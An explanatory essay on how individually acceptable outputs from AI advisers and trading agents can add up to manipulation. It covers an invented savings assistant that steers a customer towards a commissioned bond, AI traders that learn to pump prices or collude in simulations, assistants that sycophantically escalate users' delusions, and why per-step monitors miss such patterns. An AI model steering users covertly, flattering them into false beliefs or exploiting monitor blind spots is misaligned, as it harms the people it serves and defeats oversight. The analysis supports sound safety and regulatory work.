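# When individually acceptable AI outputs add up to manipulation

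## What does it mean for acceptable outputs to add up to manipulation?

An AI system that advises customers or trades in a market produces many outputs, and the people who oversee it often check them one at a time. That works when a single output is harmful by itself, as with a false statement or an illegal order. It works less well when the influence comes from the series of outputs, such as which true things the system mentions and in what sequence, or how many permitted orders it places and when. Financial lawyers have argued over a version of this problem for decades, because traders can move a price with purchases and sales that are each ordinary. Two invented cases illustrate the problem in its simplest form.

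In one case, a woman asks a savings assistant where to put £20,000. The assistant's operator earns a commission on only one product, a five-year fixed-rate savings bond. The assistant sends her twelve messages. The early ones explain how inflation reduces the value of cash and how little her current account pays. The middle ones mention easy-access accounts and correctly add that their rates can fall at any time. The assistant then introduces the bond. The eleventh message accurately states the penalty for early withdrawal, but only after she has said she wants to go ahead. The twelfth links to the application form. Every message is true and polite, and she buys the bond. If the assistant had begun by asking whether she might need the money within five years, she might have bought something else.

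In the other case, a trader, either a person or an AI agent, holds a contract whose payout rises with the closing price of a share. In the last minutes of the day, the trader places a series of buy orders for that share. Each order is normal in size and ends in a real purchase from a willing seller. Together they lift the closing price, and the contract pays more. Futures traders call this "banging the close". India's securities regulator, SEBI, made similar but provisional allegations in August 2026, when it took interim action against two entities over trading in the closing auction for the Sensex, a leading Indian share index. According to Business Today's *SEBI flags prima facie manipulation in Sensex closing auction session* (2026), the regulator pointed to sharp price movements, aggressive orders and apparent links to options positions on the index that expired that day.

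### Actions, trajectories and what a reviewer rules on

An *action* is one output of an AI system: a message, a recommendation, an order placed in a market. A *trajectory* is the ordered series of a system's actions, with the responses of the user or market in between. If a₁ is the first action and o₁ the response to it, a trajectory of n actions is

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ).

*Action-level review* accepts or rejects each action separately; write its verdict on one action as r(aₜ). *Trajectory-level review* gives a verdict on a series of actions taken together, R(τ). The whole difficulty fits on a line:

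r(a₁) = r(a₂) = … = r(aₙ) = pass does not imply R(τ) = pass.

*ToolGate* (2026), a scheme for checking the tools that language models call, counts a run as safe exactly when every step in it is safe, so safe steps add up to a safe run by definition. It then sketches a proof by induction that a condition true at the start holds to the end if every safe step preserves it. The reasoning works for a condition such as "the account is never overdrawn", which a program can test at each step, but "the customer was not steered" is much harder to write as such a test.

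Reviewers also differ in how much they can see. One may see only message four, while another may also see the three messages before it and the customer's replies, but still rule only on message four. The second reviewer's verdict is r(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to that point. *ReplayRCA* (2026) used a supervisor of this kind. Before each irreversible action by an AI agent in a simulated back office, a supervisor model received the task, the list of tools and a record of everything the agent had done. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

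History helps this reviewer, but it may not be enough to stop the savings assistant. At message four, the reviewer has seen three true statements and a fair caveat, so it has no reason to object. By message eleven, it may well notice that the withdrawal penalty has arrived late, but that message is the one that discloses the penalty, and blocking it would leave the customer worse informed. The history also doesn't include what happens next. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains monitors for agents that operate computers, labels complete runs because whether an action is safe can depend on later network activity as well as on files the agent opened earlier.

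Even reviewers who receive the full trajectory often have instructions to find the bad step in it. Under the trajectory prompt in *StepGuard* (2026), a reviewer who finds a run unsafe must name the first or main unsafe step. In *HINTBench*, a set of 596 agent runs for testing safety monitors, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) list the risky steps in each unsafe run. They made their synthetic unsafe runs by inserting one to three faults into safe ones. A run like the savings conversation, with a bad result but no faulty step, fits neither format.

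### How the parts can pass and the whole fail

In the simplest case, small amounts add up past a limit that none of them reaches alone. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulated market for testing controls on trading agents, gives an example. A *gate*, a check that can block an order before it takes effect, may reject an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) yet accept six orders for 10 lots at the same price, because it tests each order separately. A *detector*, which raises an alert afterwards, can look for the pattern across orders. Nandi and colleagues also fixed the gate by capping the total quantity that one account may have waiting in the market, so that it takes earlier orders into account. Their scripted test trader cancels most of what it displays, unlike the trader in the example above, whose orders all end in purchases, but the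 small orders add up in the same way.

Individually acceptable actions can add up to a violation without an attacker or a scheme. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of the portion reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the network then misses its required recovery time. In the paper's other example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each of them justified, and breaches an aggregate limit on observation time. Both examples are illustrations, not reported incidents. A program that keeps a running total could enforce the limits in these examples because somebody has written them down, but nobody has fixed the number of favourable sentences at which advice about savings becomes steering.

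A series can also pass review because its meaning depends on something outside it. The trader's purchases look the same as those of a pension fund that needs the shares by the end of the day, but the trader also has a *linked position*, a separate holding or reward that gains when the price or the user's choice moves. For the trader it is the contract that pays out on the closing price, and for the savings assistant it is the operator's commission. A reviewer who can't see the linked position can miss the manipulation in trajectory-level review as well as in action-level review. A complete record of the share purchases does not include a contract held at another broker, and a complete transcript of the savings conversation does not include the agreement between the operator and the bond's issuer.

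The remaining way concerns harm that appears only by comparison. A closing price of 103 shows harm only when compared with what the price would have been without the trader's orders. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, uses this kind of comparison in its *Futures Glossary*, which defines an artificial price as one higher or lower than it would have been if it had reflected supply and demand. The *baseline* is the price or choice that would have occurred without the conduct under review.

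Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, put the same idea into symbols for AI systems that carry advertising. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context. Commercial influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that the system recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with the commercial intervention π in place, minus the same probability with no intervention. The formula never mentions truth. A response can be accurate and balanced, as Qiu and Mei point out, and still direct a user towards the action that pays. They add that slow changes in a user's preferences build up over many sessions, so that no single interaction contains them.

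*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) compared single responses with a neutral baseline. It gave language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and told them to treat the facts as true. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. Across 160 scenarios, the goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it did change their order and wording. On a scale where 1 would mean a complete reversal, from adverse facts always first to favourable facts always first, the shift in order was 0.06 for GPT-5.4 and 0.17 for DeepSeek v4 in its thinking mode. A fact-checker could pass both summaries, because the slant lies in the difference between them. *JANUS* measures the text and not what readers then decide, so it doesn't show how far twelve such messages would move a customer.

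### What makes influence manipulation

Influencing someone's choice is not wrong in itself. A good financial adviser does it, and so does a tutoring program that picks the order of a pupil's exercises. *Manipulation* is influence that changes a person's choices by bypassing their judgement, or changes a price by means unrelated to supply, demand or information about value. Manipulation does not require a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and so tells the friend about real crashes that happened recently.

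Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they rely on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They did not claim that every case needs all four, and the literature has no agreed definition. The list is still useful for asking what an overseer can learn from one output. A single output can reveal something about covertness and harm, but usually very little about intent and almost nothing about incentive.

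A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Suppose the operator trained the savings assistant on completed sales. Its reward then depends on the customer's decision, so it has an incentive to change that decision. Message seven would look the same without this incentive, so the evidence for it has to come from the training set-up. The incentive also depends on the length of time over which the system collects reward. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system cannot addict a user in one step, but a capable one rewarded over many steps could try to.

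*Intent*, as they use the word, is a claim about how a system works and does not imply that the system is conscious. A system intends an influence if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that influence serves an objective. The concept is meant to separate accidents from systematic patterns, and detecting a pattern takes more than one observation. A warning attached to one easy-access account could be chance or prudence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared many book descriptions that chatbots wrote under instructions to persuade, and found a pattern. Any one caveat might have been good advice, but the chatbots attached caveats or dampening language to sponsored books 55 percentage points less often than to other books. Outright fabrication in favour of the sponsored books was only 3 points more common.

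*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. A single sentence, such as "We earn a commission on this bond", can remove much of it. If message seven lacks such a sentence, that proves little, because message two may contain it. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

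*Harm* is sometimes obvious from the action itself, as when an assistant urges a customer to gamble the rent. More often it depends on what the action is compared with. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. For the woman with £20,000, that depends on whether she will need the money before the five years are up and on what she would otherwise have bought. Whether manipulation must be harmful is disputed, since some covert nudges seem to do people good.

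### When the user does the steering

In a better-known AI safety problem, the harmless-looking steps come from a user who wants a forbidden answer, such as instructions for a weapon, and splits the request into questions that lead the model towards it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes attackers who spread a harmful goal over several turns and use the model's refusals as hints about what to try next. In the savings conversation, the assistant is leading the user, and it is the user who needs protection.

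This difference affects what a reviewer should look for. A typical successful attack ends in a forbidden answer that a reviewer could reject on sight, and the user's earlier questions help explain how it came about. The savings conversation contains no such output, and the customer's questions are what one would expect from a person with money to save. So a detector that reads whole conversations may be good at catching attackers but poor at catching an assistant that steers its user. The runs that Wang and colleagues collected are closer to the savings case, since the users' instructions are benign and nobody is attacking the agent, but the unsafe runs still contain a mistake that a reviewer could find.

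### The older form of the problem

In financial law, the trader's case is called *open-market manipulation*, which means moving a price through real, publicly executed trades that involve no false statement or fictitious sale. Fletcher's *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* gives the examples of large trades near the end of the day and aggressive short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and buys them back at a lower price. Older forms of manipulation involve a lie or sham that a court can identify, but here each transaction is lawful on its face, so a court must look elsewhere for the wrong. The two US market regulators rely on intent and treat genuine trades as manipulative if the trader meant to manipulate. Fletcher objects that intent alone does not explain how the trades hurt anyone, and would also require proof of harm to the market. An overseer of the savings assistant also has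 to choose between investigating what the system was aiming at and investigating how its messages affected the customer's decision, but has no market price with which to measure that effect.

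## Do AI systems steer markets and users through steps that each look acceptable?

AI systems have steered simulated markets through steps that each look acceptable. Algorithms given only the goal of making a profit have arrived at open-market manipulation without anyone describing it to them. The evidence on users comes from real conversations but has no comparison group. It mostly shows assistants encouraging people to continue what they had already started.

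### A trader that learned to pump a price

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether an AI trader would learn to manipulate the market if its builder had no such strategy in mind. The question matters for liability because the legal scholar Scopino had argued that, under US rules, a person who builds an AI trader without intending it to manipulate may not be responsible when it does, which would leave nobody responsible.

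The experiment took place in a software market with one share, whose true value stayed at 10,000, and 900 ordinary investors who took turns to place orders for a single share each. Each investor forecast the return on the share with the formula

r = [w₁ log(V / P) + w₂ log(P / P₀) + w₃ ε] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Here P is the current price, V the true value, P₀ the price at some earlier moment and ε random noise. A large w₁ makes an investor buy when the price is below the true value, and a large w₂ makes the investor expect a rising price to keep rising. Mizuta drew each investor's w₂ at random between 0 and 100 and the other two weights between 0 and 1, so nearly all the investors mainly followed trends.

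The AI trader followed a fixed list of 800 actions in each run of the market. Each action was to buy one share at the lowest price on offer, sell one at the highest price anyone was bidding, or do nothing. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable list. It started with 10,000 random lists, ran each one through the market, and kept the 400 that earned most. It replaced about two-thirds of the others with lists spliced together from two of those winners, and made random changes to every list outside the top 400. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations, running the market 15 million times in total.

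Following the winning list, the trader bought heavily near the start, and the price rose. The trader then bought much less, but the price kept rising because the trend followers had seen the increase and expected more. Later the trader sold its shares for more than it had paid. Mizuta called this market manipulation.

A second search was the same except that the trader's orders no longer moved the price. Developers usually evaluate trading systems this way, using a *backtest*, which calculates what a strategy would have earned at past prices. Those prices stay the same however much the strategy buys. The manipulation disappeared in this second search. The best list now tended to buy shares because they were trading below their true value, as an ordinary value investor does.

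Suppose a share costs £100 and a trader buys enough of them to push the price up to £101, paying £100.50 on average. In a backtest, the recorded price stays at £100, so buying and then selling earns nothing. In a live market without trend followers, selling pushes the price back down to £100, so the trader receives £100.50 on average and again earns nothing. But if trend followers push the price up to £103 before the trader sells, the shares sell for about £102.50 on average, a gain of £2 each. A system can discover this scheme from experience only if its training includes both its own effect on the price and other people's reaction to that effect.

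Training on past prices therefore gives some protection, but only if the system learns from nothing else. A system that keeps learning from live orders can see how the market responds to them, which past prices can't show. So can one trained in a simulator with realistic price movements, which a firm might use simply to estimate its trading costs. A language model may not need to discover the scheme through trading, because descriptions of it are common in the text such models learn from. However, the language-model traders that Nandi and colleagues tested set off alerts only for trades with themselves.

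Mizuta ran the complete search only once. Every list was tested against the same investors with the same random numbers, so the winning list fits that one market and might lose money in another. Because the trader has no strategy beyond the list, nobody can test it on new data either. Mizuta argues that one instance is enough to show that a trader can find manipulation, and that is correct. But one instance doesn't show how easily a trader would find it elsewhere, and the strong weighting on trends must have helped here. The simulated market did resemble real ones in that extreme price changes were common and turbulent periods came in clusters.

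Nobody ran the trader's orders through a compliance check, so we don't know whether they would have passed. A check on single orders would probably have found nothing to reject, because each order was for one share at a price somebody else had already offered, and each ended in a real trade. Searching for a linked position wouldn't have helped either, because the trader made its money on the same shares it had bought.

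### Traders that plan ahead

Mizuta's trader worked alone and followed a fixed list. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, studies groups of traders that respond to the market as it changes. His paper for the European Central Bank's forum, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises two 2025 working papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji.

Their traders use *Q-learning*. Each one keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state of the market s and every action a, which estimates how much that action will earn in that state. After acting, the trader updates the entry. In the textbook version, the update is

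Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the weight on the newest experience, s′ is the state that comes next, max Q(s′, a′) is the best entry for that state, and γ is the weight on later profits. The trader usually picks the action with the highest entry. Sometimes it tries a different one, less and less often as its estimates improve.

Goldstein calls the basic version reactive because the trader responds to how its past actions turned out. He, Dou and Ji used it to study collusion. In their simulated market, several algorithmic speculators receive information about changes in an asset's value and decide how hard to trade on it. If they compete, their aggressive trading worsens the price they all get. A cartel would agree to hold back and earn more in the long run. The algorithms often ended up holding back too, both when the market contained little random noise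 and when it contained a lot, but not in between. With little noise, they had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. With a lot of noise, a few bad experiences had led them to avoid aggressive strategies, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

Checking each order cannot detect this problem, because the market becomes less liquid and its prices less informative as a result of orders the algorithms did not place. The savings assistant's transcript had a similar gap, since the assistant left out a question.

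Manipulation appeared when the researchers gave the algorithms some foresight. *Coupled Q-learning*, also known as AI planning, adds structure that helps a trader anticipate events and prepare for them. In the case Goldstein describes, the asset rises in value, and the planning algorithms' buying pushes the price above that new value. They then gradually close the trade, and the price falls back to what the asset is worth. The reactive algorithms do not produce this price pattern.

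The losers are momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls them positive-feedback investors. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from £100 to £104, and the algorithms help push its price to £107. A momentum trader who buys at the top pays £3 too much. Goldstein describes the shape of the price path but gives no figures for anyone's losses. He says the algorithms coordinated without communicating or having any explicit intention to coordinate. They learned from the outcomes of their trades, and the strategies they learned complemented each other.

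This pattern would be harder to police than the one in Mizuta's market. Informed traders who buy on good news move the price towards the asset's value, which markets are supposed to reward. The later purchases that push the price too far look just like the earlier ones. Only someone who knows the true value can tell where the useful buying ended, and the researchers knew it because they had set it themselves.

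Review becomes even harder when there are several traders and each algorithm belongs to a different firm. A reviewer with one firm's complete trajectory would see a speculator that bought on good news and later took its profit. The pattern is in the combined trading, so a review of each firm's full trajectory could still pass every firm. Goldstein makes the same point about research, arguing that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough because each one learns in an environment made up of the others. He reports no test of whether single orders, or one trader's orders taken together, would have passed a review.

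### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein relies on simulations because economists have no workable theory of how large learning algorithms interact, and market data don't show which traders use which algorithms. A standard worry about experiments on people is that they may behave differently outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this worry doesn't apply to algorithms, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory or a market. He therefore considers the results credible evidence about real markets.

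That argument applies to the algorithm but not to the market around it. A Q-learning trader may well learn the same way wherever someone installs it. But real momentum traders can notice that they keep losing and change strategy, while Mizuta's simulated investors applied the same formula until the run ended. Everyone in that market could also borrow and sell shares freely and hold positions of any size, whereas a real firm has limited capital and the exchange may be watching its trades. The argument is even weaker for trading agents built on language models, which may be able to work out from their instructions that they are in a test.

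A simulation can show how a market would have behaved without the AI trader, which is impossible with a real trading day. Mizuta could run the market with and without the trader, using the same investors and the same random numbers, so the trader caused any difference between the two price paths. Researchers can also change one factor at a time. Manipulation vanished when Mizuta removed the trader's effect on prices, and it appeared when Goldstein and his co-authors replaced reactive learning with planning. The simulations are therefore good evidence about what produces manipulation, though they reveal little about how often it happens.

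The Bank of England has treated the risk as serious without waiting for a measurement of how often it occurs. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall considered whether neural networks could choose and carry out trading strategies, and warned that their incentives might diverge from the public good. He called that analysis an extended thought experiment.

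According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, one of the committee's reports also raised a more alarming possibility than an inflated share price: models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. Later in November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of aligning and controlling both individual agents and groups of interacting ones. The committee considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This resembles Goldstein's simulations, where traders who never communicate still end up acting together. The official warnings show that regulators find the mechanism plausible, but confirming it would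 take more evidence, such as order records from a real market in which somebody had identified the AI systems' trades.

### Conversations that escalate

Researchers can study how assistants affect users in real conversations, because these leave transcripts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest.

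They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. An interaction disempowers a person to the extent that it leads them to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's real values, so most of the ratings measure the *potential* for these outcomes, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as an expression of regret.

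| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none detected |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rates vary greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which accounts for about 40% of use.

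The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as agreeing with a "severe" one. Errors also matter more when the thing measured is rare. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce the 0.076% rate. But the signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because a person who regrets taking the assistant's advice may never return to say so. The difference between personal and technical subjects is large enough to be more reliable than any single rate.

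The assistant risked distorting people's beliefs most often through sycophantic validation, rather than by inventing facts. It agreed with users and praised their ideas. The second most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know. In one group of conversations, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the story grew to include organised stalking or government agencies. Sharma and colleagues grouped the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs and found that, in most groups, the distortion intensified as the conversation went on.

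They rated whole conversations and did not test whether the individual messages would have passed review. Their rating scales suggest that whether they would depends on the type of distortion. For beliefs, "severe" means that the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, which a reviewer can often see in one message. A reply that declares a government plot to be real should fail an ordinary action-level check. The scales for value judgements and actions depend on how regular or systematic the behaviour is, which a reviewer cannot tell from a single message. For example, occasionally asking for the assistant's opinion on a moral question is rated mild, doing so regularly is rated moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement is rated severe.

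In some conversations about romantic relationships, for example, the assistant wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner or a date, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait. This went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with users sending each text nearly or entirely unchanged and returning immediately for the next. A reviewer would be right to allow help with one awkward message, but by the sixtieth the assistant is conducting the relationship. Some of these conversations also included manipulative tactics to use on the other person, which a check on single messages might catch. Some users later regretted sending the assistant's messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

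It is less clear whether any of this counts as steering. In the conversations about distorted beliefs, the most common pattern was a user who actively sought the distortion and built on it, while the assistant did not push back. Nothing in the design resembles the savings assistant's commission, or a goal that the conversation was supposed to serve. There is a less direct incentive, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and developers may train models on such feedback. These conversations became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model, since the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

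The conversations also lack the baseline that the simulated markets had. Someone who convinced himself of a conspiracy with an assistant's help might have done the same with a search engine. Experiments that compare people's choices with and without a persuasive chatbot can provide that baseline, though a short experiment is a poor substitute for months of use. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, although they expect small instances of disempowerment to compound over time. If someone asked for advice about her marriage every evening for a year, data of this kind would record hundreds of separate conversations, each of which might be rated harmless.

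## How can a series of ordinary trades manipulate a price?

Mizuta's simulated trader profited by buying a share and selling it after its own purchases had helped raise the price. The legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross had argued that this should not work in a real market. In *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991), they wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory definition of manipulation. They thought the law should punish fictitious trades and leave real ones alone.

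Fischel and Ross argued that manipulation defeats itself. Suppose a share costs £100, and each share a trader buys raises the price by 1p while each share the trader sells lowers it by 1p. Buying 1,000 shares raises the price to £110, at an average cost of £105 each. Selling them brings the price back to £100 at the same average of £105, so the trader loses the trading fees. The loss is slightly larger in a real market, because dealers quote two prices and the trader buys at the higher one and sells at the lower. They concluded that anyone who tries the scheme will lose money and eventually stop, so the law doesn't need to forbid it. They also doubted that trading would move the price of a large company's shares much, since holders would happily sell and switch to a similar share.

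Fischel and Ross also argued that nobody can recognise a manipulative trade by looking at it. A purchase meant to push the price up looks the same as a purchase by someone who wants to own the share. Under a rule against manipulation, courts would have to guess at the trader's purpose, and investors would avoid some useful trades for fear that a court might guess wrong. An overseer who checks an AI system's orders one at a time has the same difficulty, though Fischel and Ross thought it was a reason to have no rule at all.

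### Paying more than necessary

*$850,000 in Six Minutes* (Thel, 1993) defended the ban on manipulation. According to that defence, as set out in *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001), well-informed investors who want to own a share try to pay as little as possible. Other people therefore treat reported prices as the result of trades between buyers who wanted a low price and sellers who wanted a high one. Someone who buys above the lowest available price to raise the price misleads everyone who relies on it.

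A reviewer can check records of the other offers at the time to see whether the buyer overpaid. One overpriced purchase proves little, since the buyer may have been in a hurry, but it is harder to explain why a trader would repeatedly overpay when cheaper shares were on offer.

Yadlin agrees with much of this but denies that pushing up a price always misleads people. A trader may believe that a share is worth more than its price but be unable to wait for the price to rise, perhaps because too much of the trader's money is in that one company. Bidding the price up before selling then moves it closer to what the trader thinks the share is worth. Yadlin tested the idea on 45 stocks from a decade of Israeli manipulation indictments. Across the whole group, investors would have done well to accept the regulator's view that the price was inflated and sell. But the 22 most easily traded stocks went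 on to earn significantly more than normal, which suggests that some of the accused traders had been right about them. The sample is small and includes only cases that the regulator chose to prosecute, but the result weakens the inference that a price is false because a trader meant to raise it.

### When prices rise more easily than they fall

The break-even calculation assumes that selling lowers the price by as much as buying raised it. Dealers raise their quotes when they see more buying than selling because they can't tell whether a buyer knows something they don't. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, give an example in which selling lowers those quotes by less than buying raises them. A manipulator buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, and quotes rise by 10 cents a day, from about $10 to about $11 over the ten days. The manipulator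 then sells 1,000 shares a day for ten days, but quotes fall by only 5 cents a day. The average purchase price is $10.55 and the average sale price is $10.75, so the manipulator makes $2,000 on 10,000 shares.

The scheme pays on average only if the manipulator can predict the difference. Fox and colleagues describe three situations in which that may be possible:

- Shortly before a company announces its earnings, dealers worry more than usual that a buyer has inside information, so they react strongly to orders. After the announcement they react less.
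- Many investors may have left instructions to buy automatically if the price rises past a certain level. The manipulator's purchases set off these instructions, which push the price up further.
- There may be unusually few shares on offer near the current price, so that a modest amount of buying uses them up, while there are plenty of buyers waiting when the manipulator comes to sell.

The trend followers in Mizuta's market had a similar effect, because they went on buying after the trader had slowed down.

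*Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1992) gives a more general reason for the difference. People who need cash may have to sell at once, but people with cash to invest can usually choose when to buy. When few ordinary investors are buying, a purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from someone with private information, so dealers have reason to react to it more strongly.

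Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (1992) had already shown in a mathematical model that a trader with no information can profit from trading alone. Other investors in the model can't tell whether a large buyer knows that the share is cheap or is only trying to raise its price. As long as some large buyers do know something, it is reasonable for investors to pay more when one appears, and a manipulator can exploit that. The result disproves the claim that the scheme can never be profitable, but it doesn't show how often the right conditions arise. Fox and colleagues point out that the period before an earnings announcement is risky for a manipulator too. If insiders are trading then, they may be trading the other way, and the manipulator could end up with a large holding just as bad news comes out.

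Fox and colleagues also partly answer the argument that manipulative trades are impossible to recognise. They accept the argument for trading before an announcement, where only direct evidence such as an email could separate a manipulator from an investor who had researched the company. In the other two situations, the manipulator has to place small orders first to find out whether the automatic orders exist or whether few shares are on offer. They would therefore penalise a run of purchases followed by a run of sales at a profit, or the reverse, if the trader had first tested the market this way. A check on single orders could not apply that rule, because it depends on three stages of trading and their sequence.

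### A definition that applies only to sequences

Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation without mentioning purpose or harm. Let q₁, q₂, …, q_N be a trader's orders, positive for purchases and negative for sales, and let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the prices at which they trade. The orders form a *round trip* if the trader ends with as many shares as at the start:

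q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N = 0.

With fixed trading costs c, the profit is

π = −(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Nq_N) − c,

and the round trip is a price manipulation if its expected profit is above zero. An honest investor also expects to profit from buying a share and selling it later, but the trader in this model has no special knowledge of what the share is worth. Any expected profit must come from the way prices respond to the trader's own orders.

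Manipulation is a property of the whole sequence of trades, and even changing their order can remove it. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by £1, an order for 1,000 shares moves it by only £3, and each order trades at the resulting price. Starting at £100, a trader places ten orders to buy 100 shares each, at prices from £101 to £110, for a total of £105,500. One order to sell all 1,000 shares then lowers the price to £107 and brings in £107,000, a profit of £1,500. If the trader instead borrows the shares and places the large sale first, it brings in only £97,000 and the ten purchases cost £102,500, so the same eleven orders lose £5,500.

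Huberman and Stanzl proved that if the relationship between a trade's size and its lasting effect on the price stays the same over time, it must be a straight line to rule out such profits. Doubling the order must double the lasting effect, and a sale must lower the price as much as an equal purchase raises it. The share that moves by 1p for every share traded meets both conditions, which is why the round trip broke even. Some empirical studies had found curved relationships. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that either manipulation is possible in those markets or the studies had the wrong model, for instance because they mixed up temporary and lasting effects.

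Even a straight-line relationship between trade size and price change can allow manipulation if its slope changes during the day. In one of their examples, the price starts at 10 and moves by 1 for every share traded in the first two rounds, but doesn't move at all in the third. A trader who buys three shares at 13 in the first round and three more at 16 in the second can sell all six at 16 in the third, for a profit of 9. A trading agent could discover this strategy just by learning that its orders move prices more at some times than at others.

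An overseer would struggle to apply the definition to a real trader, who usually has some opinion about what a share is worth. The overseer would first have to work out how much of the expected profit came from that opinion and how much from the trader's effect on the price. The basic definition also leaves out any gain the trader makes elsewhere.

### The contract on the side

A trader with a linked position can profit even if selling lowers the price as much as buying raises it. In the earlier example of the £100 share, buying 1,000 shares and selling them again lost £100 in fees. If the trader also holds a contract that pays the difference between the closing price and £100 on each of 5,000 shares, the same trades can make money. Buying the 1,000 shares just before the close raises the closing price to £110, so the contract pays £50,000. After selling the shares and paying the fees, the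 trader has made £49,900.

The scheme survives a much worse outcome on the shares. If the price drops back to £100 immediately after the close, the trader loses £5 on each share, or £5,000, and is still £44,900 ahead. In general, if buying N shares raises the price by kN, the loss on the shares in this case is ½kN². A contract on H units gains HkN. Ignoring fees, the contract more than covers the loss whenever

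H > N/2.

In the example, that means a contract on more than 500 units, or 510 if it also has to cover the £100 in fees.

If the trader splits the purchases into 100 orders of ten shares, each order raises the price by 10p and adds £500 to the value of the contract. Huberman and Stanzl's test would not detect manipulation if applied to the share trades alone, because the trader loses money on them.

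Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known American case from the 1980s. The investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held a large block of shares in Gulf & Western, whose chairman had agreed to buy back Boesky's shares, but only at the market price. Boesky told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if the shares traded at $45. The next morning Mulheren's firm placed orders for 75,000 shares, more than twice what the whole market had traded so far that day, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn called to accept the company's offer. They sold about 6.7 million shares at $45 and received roughly $1.68 million more than they would have at the earlier price. The shares closed at $43.63, which left Mulheren with a loss of $64,406.

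Yadlin puts Boesky's own gain at $850,000, the figure in Thel's title. A jury accepted that Mulheren had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky, but Mulheren won his appeal. If the jury was right, Mulheren lost money on the orders he placed, while Boesky held the linked position. The savings assistant's relationship to its operator is similar.

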